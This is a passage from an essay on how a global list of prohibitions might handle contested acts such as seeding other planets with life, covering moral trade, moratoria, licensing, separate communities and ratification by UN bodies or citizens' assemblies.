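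Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who founded the movement called cosmism, made one of the earliest arguments for settling space. He believed that people had a duty to use science to raise all their ancestors from the dead, and that the resurrected would need other planets to live on.

The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, another cosmist, also wanted humanity to fill space. But he thought advanced beings should painlessly end primitive life on other planets so that it would not suffer through evolution. He would presumably have supported settlement and opposed panspermia.

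Christians have disagreed about space too. Mautner suggests that a Creator who formed life would want it to spread. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis feared what humans would do to other creatures. In his essay *Religion and Rocketry* (1958), he wondered whether God had placed worlds so far apart as a quarantine, to stop a fallen species from infecting the others.

Latter-day Saint scripture teaches that God created worlds without number and that they are inhabited. A believer might therefore doubt that life on Earth is unique, and see less need to seed other planets. The church leader Joseph Fielding Smith reportedly said in 1961 that God never intended people to leave the Earth, and admitted after the Moon landings that he had been wrong. This objection to space travel faded once people had reached the Moon, much as early objections to in vitro fertilisation faded after the procedure had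 succeeded.

Opinion surveys provide little evidence about what most people would forbid. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey about NASA's work, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority, and only 11% said the same of sending people to Mars. But someone can think a Mars mission is a waste of money without wanting to ban it. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) reports that 24% of respondents chose ensuring humanity's survival as their main reason for colonising space, and 18% chose spreading life. These figures don't show how many people oppose colonising space.

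Few comparable surveys exist outside North America and Europe, and pollsters have rarely asked about seeding planets with life. The few religious statements available are not a substitute for surveys, since each came from one leader, committee or writer.

### Why dividing up space would not settle the dispute

The table shows how the main views might apply to each act. The entries are partly inferred, since few of these writers discuss all three acts.

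| View | Sending microbes to lifeless worlds | Human settlement | Self-copying probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mautner's life-centred ethics | Wants it soon | Wants it | Acceptable only if biological life stays in control |
| Utilitarian who counts future lives in full | Would wait until good lives were likely | Wants it once it is safe | Wants them once they are safe |
| Tomasik and O'Brien on suffering | Would forbid it | Could accept it without wild ecosystems | Would forbid them if they might create suffering |
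| Deudney on security | No clear objection | Would forbid it on a large scale | Would probably forbid them |
| Rolston on untouched worlds | Would protect many worlds from it | Could accept it on some worlds | Would forbid them if they used up whole worlds |

People can sometimes end a moral dispute by living under different laws in different places. Space seems ideal for this because there is so much of it, and this solution might work for someone like Rolston. Martin Elvis and Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that humans use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System and leave the rest as wilderness. Under this limit, people who want mines and people who want wilderness could both get much of what they want.

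The same bargain would not satisfy Tomasik or O'Brien. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* notes that a location away from Earth is not ethically special. An animal that starves on a planet belonging to Mautner's supporters suffers just as much as one that starves anywhere else. People who object to suffering would receive an empty region of space they never wanted, while Mautner's supporters filled their own region with animals that the objectors regard as victims. Someone who objects to harming alien microbes would have the same complaint.

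Dividing space would also be hard to reverse, whereas a decision not to launch can be changed the following year. A faster spacecraft might overtake a slow probe, but nobody could catch one travelling at nearly the speed of light. Once microbes had spread across a planet, removing them all would probably be impossible. If a probe had copied itself, someone would have to find every copy.

### A temporary ban

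Sandberg says that he and Soryl lean towards opposite moral views, with one giving more weight to life itself and the other to how living beings feel. In passages quoted by Centauri Dreams, they nevertheless both call for a moratorium on panspermia technology until there is a clear strategy for avoiding astronomical suffering. Sivula also concludes that humanity should hold back for now, although he thinks panspermia could be extremely good. These are only three academics, but they endorse the same rule for different moral reasons, as in an overlapping consensus.

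Soryl and Sandberg estimate that each year of waiting puts about three galaxies, with roughly a billion potentially habitable planets, permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding. Billions of galaxies are still within reach. If the number is four billion, a century's delay would lose about 300 of them, or less than one ten-millionth of the total. A utilitarian who agreed with Bostrom's reasoning would gladly accept that loss for even a tiny increase in safety.

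The risk of human extinction gives Mautner's side a better reason to hurry, because humanity could die out before launching anything. Sivula cites Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of not surviving the next century. The moratorium could include an exception for when extinction looked likely. Milligan has similarly suggested that people could accept a greater risk to alien life if the danger to humanity grew. Tomasik and O'Brien would probably reject the exception, because they fear what would evolve after a successful launch. The exception would be less necessary if a global enforcer had already reduced the risk of extinction.

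A moratorium could apply only to launches out of the Solar System that carry living organisms or self-copying machines, leaving telescopes, ordinary probes and Moon bases unaffected. The proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would stop probes sent to colonise parts of space that had been claimed prematurely, but not a capsule of microbes sent without any claim to territory. Deudney and Nygren would not get what they asked for, but neither would have an obvious reason to prefer no rule. Mautner would be harder to persuade about microbes, but the limit on self-copying machines would help keep biological life in control.

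The two sides would probably argue most about how the moratorium should end. Soryl and Sandberg want "widespread agreement" before anyone launches. If this meant unanimity, people who oppose creating wild animals could keep the ban in place forever. If the moratorium lapsed after 50 years, supporters of panspermia would only have to wait, and their opponents would have little reason to trust the deal.

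Enforcement would depend on inspecting spacecraft before launch. That is easier than searching every biology laboratory, because rockets are large and launches are hard to hide. But a kilogram of spores could fit inside an ordinary scientific probe, and the people running a mission may not know what they are carrying, as happened with the tardigrades on the Moon.

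## What happens when a contested ban is left off the list

If governments could not agree even on a moratorium, seeding other planets would stay off the prohibition list, and anyone with a suitable rocket could do it. Every other contested act that the drafters leave off the list would also be allowed. This gives the permissive side what it asked for, even if the drafters think of it as staying out of the dispute. The enforcer protects that side's right to act. Some of what that side does will be irreversible, and in some cases it will also grow richer than the people who refuse to take part.

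### The right to act

A restrictive community could still ban the act on its own territory. It could no longer use force to stop anyone else, because the enforcer would prevent it from attacking its neighbours, however monstrous it thought their behaviour.

Leaving a contested ban off the list can protect the practice it would have forbidden. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports and seized or burned slave ships, although the two countries were at peace. Within months Brazil passed a law against the slave trade and began to enforce it. Suppose a global enforcer had existed then, whose list banned attacks between states but omitted slavery because too many governments profited from it. The enforcer would have turned the British ships back, and the traders would have carried on under its protection. It would also have prevented many religious wars, which is a good reason to protect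 countries from each other's moral convictions, but it would not have been neutral about slavery.

American politicians had the same argument a few years later. Senator Stephen Douglas held that the national government should take no position on slavery, because Americans disagreed about it, and should let the settlers of each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that this made sense only if slavery was not a serious wrong. In a 1994 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, the philosopher Michael Sandel asked how Rawls could avoid siding with Douglas, since Rawls also wanted to settle political questions without relying on any comprehensive doctrine.

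Rawls can answer that his political conception treats all citizens as free and equal, which rules out slavery without appealing to religion. This works because hardly anyone now denies that enslaved people were persons, but it doesn't work when people disagree about who is a person. Sandel gives the example of abortion, arguing that if the Catholic Church is right about the fetus, leaving the decision to individuals permits something terrible. A drafter who leaves it to individuals is therefore assuming that the Church is wrong or that other considerations matter more, and a drafter who leaves the treatment of digital minds to individuals is making the same kind of assumption about them.

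In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. Institutions are neutral in aim if nobody designs them to favour a particular comprehensive doctrine, and neutral in effect if they leave every doctrine equally able to win and keep followers. Rawls thought institutions could be neutral in aim but not in effect, because any set of basic institutions changes which ways of life do well. For instance, a religion that can survive only by using the state to suppress its rivals will disappear from a free society. Following Isaiah Berlin, he held that every social world involves loss, and that some of the losses are regrettable even if nobody has been unfair.

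The drafters of a short list might omit a ban on digital persons because they could not agree on one, without hoping that digital persons would flourish. Their list would be neutral in aim, but neither a short list nor a longer one can be neutral in effect. Rawls is right that this alone does not make either list unjust. But his examples mostly concern believers whose own way of life declines. Someone who thinks a permitted act kills innocent people is objecting on behalf of the victims, and pointing out that every society loses something does little to answer that objection.

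### Acts that nobody can undo

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) looks for events this century that could easily go differently and that will predictably affect how good the future is for as long as civilisation lasts. His candidates include the widespread settlement of space and the design of new kinds of beings, both of which involve contested bans. Such an event can have lasting effects even if things keep changing afterwards. Microbes seeded on a lifeless planet would keep evolving for billions of years, but the lifeless planet would be gone.

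The order of decisions matters when an act is irreversible. If the drafters allow the act and the restrictive side wins the argument 50 years later, a ban may come too late. If they forbid it, the permissive side can still win the argument later, lift the ban and go ahead, though it will have lost the time in between. That delay may matter a great deal, since patients could die waiting for a forbidden treatment. A permanent ban could also be almost as hard to reverse as the act itself if, as in the night-watchman proposal, every major power had a veto.

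### How growth shifts power

Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One uses a disputed technology and grows by 3% a year, while the other refuses it and grows by 1%. After 100 years, the first group's resources have multiplied by about 19.2 and the second's by about 2.7, so the first holds about 88% of the total. It holds about 73% after 50 years and 98% after 200. If the first group starts with a tenth of the total, it still overtakes the other after about 112 years.

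The slower group has lost influence, even though it is almost three times as rich as when it started. It can pay for a much smaller share of the world's research, advertising and political campaigns. If the enforcer settled disputes by a bargain weighted by power, the group's weight would have fallen from a half to about an eighth. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call this asymmetric growth. Through it, people with one set of values can come to control most of the world's resources without persuading or coercing anyone.

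Advanced AI could make the change much faster. If the two growth rates were 30% and 10%, the first group would reach 88% in under twelve years.

The example assumes that the gap in growth lasts, that the slower group never adopts the technology and that it gains nothing from trading with the faster one. Some members would probably give in, especially parents worried about their children's prospects. That would raise the average income of the group's original members but leave fewer people who hold its values. People who favor restrictions are usually told that nobody is forcing them to use the technology, which is true but somewhat overlooks this pressure to adopt it.

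However, leaving a ban off the list shifts power to the permissive side only if the disputed act itself makes people richer or more numerous. Copying digital workers would probably do that, but sending microbes to a distant planet would not. Growth also does not always help the permissive side. Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly discuss saving and family size, and suggest that people who care about the distant future may save more and perhaps have more children. The Amish reject much modern technology, yet their numbers have been doubling about every 20 years because they have large families.

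### What a ban takes from the minority

The opposite mistake is to forbid something that a minority rightly values. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, the majority could ban goods that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values very highly. Suppose 90 people would each lose 1 unit of value if an act were legal, and ten people would each gain 20. The majority would vote for a ban, even though the minority's gain of 200 is more than twice the majority's loss of 90. Majority rule can also wrongly allow an act, as it would if the 90 each gained 1 and the ten each lost 20.

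The warning matters more in the long run, because Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a narrow range of futures would be anywhere near as good as possible. If they are right, a ban that looks harmless to nearly everyone could rule out most of the value the future could have had. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could argue that most rich countries have banned the best things money can buy. The comparison is imperfect because legislators also had health in mind, but it shows how little weight a majority may give to an experience its members have never had.

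A worldwide ban on in vitro fertilisation in 1978, when many people condemned it, would have prevented more than ten million births if it had lasted. It would also have hidden the mistake, because no healthy IVF children would have been born anywhere to help change people's minds. When a short list omits a ban that turns out to be necessary, people can at least see the damage, though they may not be able to repair it.

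### Paying people to act or refrain

If one side cares much more about the ban than the other, it could offer something in exchange for the other's agreement. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

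Ord uses "the default" to mean what happens if the parties do not trade. A prohibition list sets that default for the whole world, so it determines who has to compensate whom.

Suppose the restrictive side would lose 3 from an act, meaning it would pay up to 3 to prevent the act and accept any payment above 3 to allow it. Suppose also that the two sides split the difference when they make a deal. The table shows the results if the permissive side would gain 2 or 5 from the act. All results are relative to a world with no act and no payment.

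| Permissive side's gain from the act | Rule on the list | Result | Permissive side | Restrictive side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Allowed | Restrictive side pays 2.5, and the act does not happen | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | Banned | No deal, and the act does not happen | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Allowed | No deal, and the act happens | +5 | −3 |
| 5 | Banned | Permissive side pays 4, and the act happens | +1 | +1 |

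Whether or not the ban is on the list, the act happens if the permissive side gains 5 from it and doesn't happen if that side gains 2. The economist Ronald Coase would have predicted this from his work on pollution and other nuisances in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). But leaving the ban off the list makes a large difference to who ends up better off. If the gain is 2, the restrictive side has to pay to prevent an act that the ban would have prevented for free. If the gain is 5, the act happens and the restrictive side gets no compensation.

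These results depend on strong assumptions, and the most doubtful is that both sides can afford to pay. Suppose the permissive side gains 2 from the act, while the restrictive side would still demand at least 3 to allow it but has only 1 to spend. If the list allows the act, it happens, because the permissive side will refuse an offer of 1. If the list bans it, the permissive side cannot offer enough to get permission, so the list determines whether the act happens. A group that had grown at 1% for a century while its rivals grew at 3% could easily be in the restrictive side's position.

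### Why people might not make the deals

Each side also consists of many people. A million opponents might each be willing to give $3 to stop a company from doing something worth $2 million to it. Together they could pay, but each would rather keep the $3 and let the others stop the company. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) reaches a fairly pessimistic conclusion about whether contracts could solve this problem. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if a single person refuses. If it needs only 90% of them, each person can refuse and hope that enough others will sign. In the note's model, contracts of this kind usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are extremely large.

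Superintelligent advisers would make contracts easier to arrange but might not remove the incentive to let others pay. Forethought suggests that people could alter themselves to stop caring about the shared goal, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. It concludes that government taxation is probably still the best way to fund such goals. A minimal global enforcer would not tax anyone for this purpose, so the opponents would need their own government to do so.

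Under a ban, the company would instead need permission from a million people, any of whom could hold out for more money. So the drafters' initial rule will tend to last, even if a different one would leave both sides better off.

Trust is another difficulty. Ord distinguishes factual trust, that the other party is keeping its promise, from counterfactual trust, that it would have behaved differently without the deal. Inspections and deposits can help with factual trust. Counterfactual trust is much harder to establish, because even Paul may not know whether he would have given up meat anyway. People could also take up an offensive practice so that someone will pay them to stop. Ord thinks this would limit the benefits of moral trade without making it harmful overall, since people who expected their offers to make things worse would stop making them.

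Deliberate threats are more worrying. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Alice, who does not care about animals, threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. To enforce a ban on extortion, an enforcer would have to tell whether she was making a threat or had wanted to treat animals that way all along. A ban on mistreating animals would remove her threat, but it would also give other people a reason to exaggerate their moral objections in the hope of being paid to drop them.

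Some people won't violate a sacred value for any amount of money, and Tomasik (2013) notes in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that offering money tends to make people less willing to compromise. They seem more willing to trade one sacred value for another, so a religious group that refused cash might accept protection for its holy places.

There is some evidence that ordinary people would accept moral trades. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, ran two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. He asked about deals in which two opponents, each planning to donate to their own side, would both give to a neutral cause instead. Large majorities were open to this when the donations concerned party politics. Support was lower, but still above half, when they concerned abortion.

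The people who would matter most in a dispute over global bans were the least willing to make deals. Pelc found less support for the deals among people with strong views, religious believers and conservatives, and more among people who judge acts by their consequences. The most common practical worry was that the other side would cheat, followed by discomfort with treating beliefs as things to trade. People became less willing when Pelc mentioned that American legislators trade votes, perhaps because they disapprove of legislators doing so. Redirecting a donation is also a much smaller concession than allowing what one regards as murder.

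Governments and charities already make some deals of this kind. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia agreed to protect areas of the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 similar swaps since then. Norway and other rich countries also pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil. These cases are relatively easy because both sides valued the forest and disagreed only about how much it was worth, and neither thought the other was asking it to tolerate a crime.

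### Compromises without money

The parties can often do better by changing the details of an act than by one compensating the other for it. Tomasik imagines that deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, each have a 50% chance of controlling the future. If each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead keep the large animals and some of every species, and remove most of the insects and other animals that the ecologists care about least. If each side values this compromise at 60, both should prefer it to fighting.

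The compromise works because each side gets most of what it wants from part of the world. It would fail if either side's gains grew faster than its share of resources. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. For that person, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of everything is better than a guaranteed half.

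A more common obstacle, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, is that once people are extremely rich, they may mainly want things where twice as much is always twice as good, such as galaxies full of their favourite kind of life. Two groups like this gain little from trade unless one use of resources can satisfy both. Similar beliefs do not necessarily help, since two people who want the universe to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

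Timing also matters, because a bargain reflects the parties' power when they make it. Tomasik reluctantly accepts this and says that a small movement that expects to grow should not settle too early for too little. By the same reasoning, a group that expects to shrink should bargain at once. In the growth example, the group that rejects the technology would get its best terms at the start, while it still held half of the resources.

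### Compensation

Drafters could leave a ban off the list but require the permissive side to compensate the restrictive side. Compensation would work best for differences in growth. If two groups started with equal wealth and grew at 3% and 1% a year for a century, the richer group could make them equal again by handing over about 43% of its wealth. But the enforcer or another world body would need the power to tax in order to collect the money, and supporters of a short list want to avoid creating that power.

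Compensation works much less well when people object on behalf of victims. Paying people who oppose creating digital minds does nothing for a digital mind that suffers, and the opponents might feel like accomplices if they accept the money. Outsiders may also want to stop a rich group from paying a poor one to give up its objections. Hild and Schmidhäuser (2026), in *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets*, asked 1,073 people in the United States and several European countries about transactions that many find repugnant. Inequality between the buyer and the seller raised people's willingness to prevent the transaction by 21%. The experiment described individuals, so it provides only suggestive evidence about deals between whole communities.

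### Separate communities

Nozick, whose minimal state inspired the night-watchman proposal, also described a framework for people who want different societies. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lets anyone found a community, persuade others to join and set its rules. Because members are free to leave, a community could abolish private property or require daily prayer, which the minimal state itself may not do. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* recommends a novel, *The Accord*, in which a permanent night watchman presides over an archipelago of such communities.

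Letting each community set its own rules, and letting people leave, works well for disputes about how consenting adults should live, such as those over polygamy, drugs or working hours. It works less well for children, who do not choose their community and may never hear about the alternatives. It fails when the alleged victims cannot leave, as with embryos, farm animals and digital people whose owners control the computers they run on.

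Nozick distinguished "existential" utopians, who only want their kind of community to exist, from "missionary" ones, who want to persuade everyone to join it, and "imperialistic" ones, who would force everyone into it. He expected only the imperialists to reject his framework. On this classification, anyone who wants an act forbidden everywhere is an imperialist about that act. Nozick fits that description too, since his own state would forbid murder and theft in every community, and he thought his list of universal prohibitions was the right one. The label therefore doesn't by itself discredit a proposed ban.

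Separation might work on a much larger scale in space. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with fairly ordinary values could have the Milky Way, while utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible could fill all the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want, but this would not satisfy people who object to suffering wherever it occurs.

It would also be very hard to police. Tomasik calculates that a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster would need about 110 million years to hear from its most distant members and send back a decision. If a galaxy destroyed its rivals' inspectors, the others might never be able to prove it. He therefore thinks the factions should divide space, or agree on what to send there, before the first self-copying probes leave.

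### Moratoria

A moratorium addresses irreversibility most directly, because it keeps both outcomes possible while people learn more. It also prevents one group from using the disputed technology to outgrow the other. It works best when the dispute is about facts. In 1974, biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. The following February, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. Few of them had objected to the experiments in principle, so agreeing on precautions settled most of the dispute.

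In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, and promised to assess whale stocks and consider new catch limits by 1990. It has never lifted the moratorium. Some species recovered well enough that their numbers alone would no longer justify a complete ban, but by then several governments opposed killing whales for profit at all, and ending the moratorium requires three-quarters of the votes. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and also resumed commercial whaling.

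Permissive governments could reasonably conclude from the whaling moratorium that a temporary ban may become permanent. Norway and Japan could get out of it, but a global enforcer would not allow that. Yet if the moratorium had expired automatically in 1990, governments that opposed whaling on principle would have gained nothing lasting. The length of a moratorium therefore matters less than what happens if the parties still disagree when it ends.

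### Licensing

Licensing allows an act only in approved cases. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Campaigners who want to ban the method reach a compromise with the company, which may use it only if it convinces an ethics committee that it has a clear need. Most of the suffering stops, and the company keeps the uses that matter most to it.

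Britain has regulated research on human embryos in a similar way since 1990. Scientists need a licence and may not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. This has given researchers stable rules and reassured many people who were uneasy about the work. It has not satisfied those who believe that an embryo is a person from conception, because they regard a licence as permission to kill. They also feared that the limit would move, and in 2024 the licensing authority recommended extending it to 28 days.

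Licensing is therefore most useful when the restrictive side mainly objects to how often or how carelessly people do something. It also requires much more judgement than a simple ban. Inspectors can usually tell whether somebody has used a forbidden method, but under licensing a committee has to decide whether the need for it was great enough. A global enforcer that ran such committees would become a regulator of research and industry, and both sides would have strong reasons to fight over who sat on them.

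## Procedures for ratifying a global list of bans

A moratorium, a licence or a payment helps only if someone can agree to it on behalf of people who reject each other's values. Drafters of the list have to choose who proposes bans, who deliberates, who votes, how large a majority they need, whether they vote on each ban separately, and how later voters can amend the list. These choices can determine which bans are on it.

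### Who proposes

A proposer has a lot of power when voters can only accept or refuse. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled votes on school budgets in which officials propose a sum and the schools get a fixed fallback amount if voters refuse it. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. Officials can get up to 120 if the fallback is 80, and up to 180 if it is 20.

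If governments don't ratify a list of bans, the result might be an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Governments that feared this race enough would accept a list full of clauses they disliked, so it would be dangerous to let the list be proposed by the state or company closest to building the system that would enforce the bans worldwide.

The United Nations is the obvious alternative because almost every state belongs to it. In August 2025 its members agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives them modest powers. The panel's 40 experts write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary. Both bodies cover only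 non-military AI, so they cannot consider autonomous weapons or AI control of nuclear launches, which are among the most popular candidates for a ban.

The consensus lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

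The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also identified a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear (United Nations, 2026).

The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. In a closing speech transcribed in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a co-chair reported more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures, just over 3,000 participants and 163 countries, perhaps because some people registered but did not attend.

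The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging convergence: AI has great promise if people weigh it against the risks; poorer countries need investment and skills; human rights, especially children's, matter at every stage of an AI system's life; and nobody can govern AI alone. None of these is a prohibition. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include some, such as bans on social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

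States seem to lack shared principles as well as practical mechanisms, although the co-chair said in the closing speech that only the mechanisms were missing. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Access to AI technology was the only recurring theme on which the scholars thought states could make real commitments.

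Developing countries might accept some AI bans in return for computing power and training. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 included a similar exchange, in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must first consult governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas". A proposed ban could enter the UN process there, though probably not if the United States opposed it.

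### Who deliberates

Diplomats negotiate on behalf of governments, and most of the people they represent hear about the result afterwards. Citizens' assemblies are meant to involve the public earlier. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time and expert evidence, and ask them for recommendations.

The first worldwide citizens' assembly was the Global Assembly of 2021, on the climate and ecological crisis. Its organisers used NASA population density data to choose 100 places (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), and local organisations recruited a member near each. Sixty members came from Asia and 17 from Africa, and 70 earned ten dollars a day or less, according to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and 98 of the 100 finished.

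The Global Assembly's members asked for a global ban on ecocide, meaning severe and lasting damage to ecosystems. They wanted it to become a crime in international and national law, and governments to enforce the ban consistently (*Global Assembly demands climate action*).

*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), found that the assembly's members had diverse backgrounds but much less diverse opinions. Most called for fairer and faster climate action. Hardly anyone doubted that climate change is real or, at the other end of the debate, questioned an economy based on growth. Members often described the assembly as a classroom, with facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates. The experts had recorded their testimony in advance, so members had little chance to challenge it. The quality of translation varied, and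 the assembly had trouble influencing the 2021 UN climate conference.

Curato and colleagues interviewed mainly disadvantaged members, and other members may have found it easier to take part. But the researchers' criticism is credible, partly because their centre had helped to found the assembly. It is more serious for a prohibition list than for climate policy, because agreement among 100 people who heard the same lesson is weak evidence that Catholics, Buddhists and utilitarians could each accept a ban for their own reasons.

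A successor assembly met between January and March 2026 to discuss food and climate. Its 105 members, from about 60 countries and territories, deliberated for 42 hours, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. Rich Wilson, who works for one of the organisers, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) that each of the 22 recommendations won at least 85% support. Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the deliberations.

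Wilson takes the shift as proof that people "get there by themselves" given time and evidence. The organisers' choice of evidence could also explain it. A second assembly with different experts would help distinguish the two explanations. Still, 85% agreement among people from so many countries is impressive, especially on a subject that involves religion, livelihoods and what people eat.

### The assembly on genome editing that has not met

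Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020), in *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, proposed a similar assembly on a subject much closer to a prohibition list. At least 100 people, chosen by lottery to vary in nationality, religion, education and income, would meet for a week or more. Their first question might be whether there should be any global principles for genome editing, and they could choose to leave the matter to each country. Drafters of a prohibition list could usefully offer the same option, because allowing an assembly to choose only between bans favors the restrictive side from the start.

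The assembly's report would have no legal force. Dryzek and colleagues wanted the assembly because voters cannot elect a world parliament, experts have no special authority over public values, and people chosen by lottery have no cause to defend and can weigh the arguments more like a jury.

Two national juries met first. In June 2021, 23 Australians deliberated for four days in Canberra and made twelve recommendations, though their interim report, quoted in *Genome Editing* (2021), described important differences among them. In September 2022, 21 British people from families affected by genetic conditions discussed whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow editing embryos for serious conditions, and most said yes (Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023)). It was reasonable to ask them, but they were not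 a representative sample of the country, and someone who objects to editing on religious grounds would want other people on the jury too.

*What’s the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024) reports that a promised briefing for policymakers was still unavailable two years later. The global assembly does not appear to have met, although Participedia, a database of public participation, lists it as ongoing.

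### Larger consultations

Other organisers have accepted less depth in order to include more people. In December 2022 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries in a Community Forum on bullying in virtual reality. Participants talked in small online groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. A control group answered the survey without deliberating, so Stanford's researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of events in the news. A second forum in 2023 asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about AI chatbots. Participants largely accepted chatbots that behave like humans, provided users know they are talking to a chatbot.

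This design is much better for measuring how opinion changes. Its weakness is that Meta chose the subjects and was free to ignore the answers.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, has run a series called Global Dialogues since 2024. In each round, about 1,000 people from more than 60 countries write answers to questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. Analysts can then look for statements that people of every region or religion support, which is close to the search for an overlapping consensus. But the participants are internet users who join online panels, and they spend far less time on the questions than members of an assembly do.

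### Objections to choosing people by lottery

A group of 100 people cannot include every worldview. Sikhs make up about 0.3% of humanity, so a random group of 100 has about a 75% chance of containing no Sikhs. With 1,000 members, the chance falls to about 5%. Organisers can reserve places for small religions, but then they must decide which worldviews count, and a group of 100 soon runs out of places.

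The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that when a lottery-chosen group studies an issue, it changes its mind, while everyone else has heard none of the arguments. If the group's decision is binding, everyone else has to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Dryzek and colleagues avoid this problem by making their assembly advisory. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens was also advisory. It recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. An advisory assembly answers Lafont's objection well as long as a real vote follows. No worldwide referendum has ever been held, so for a global list, governments might vote instead.

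Critics also suspect that organisers get the result they want by choosing the question and the experts. The 2021 evaluation gives this suspicion some support, and Curato and colleagues recommend letting people outside the organising group help set the agenda. Rival organisers could go further by running separate assemblies, for example in China, the United States and Nigeria, each with its own experts. If all of them endorsed a ban, no single organiser could have produced the result. But governments would have to not interfere with the lotteries. Dryzek and colleagues warn of political interference, and say that in some places organisers might have to defend random sampling to people who think only elders should speak.

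In the foreword to the evaluation, Dryzek reasonably replies that the alternatives are bad too, since governments speak for many people who never elected them and the campaign groups at international meetings come mostly from rich countries.

### AI as a drafter of common ground

In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system revises it.

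The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The results held up in a virtual assembly representative of the British population. The human mediators were other participants, who were paid a bonus for good statements, so professional mediators might have done better.

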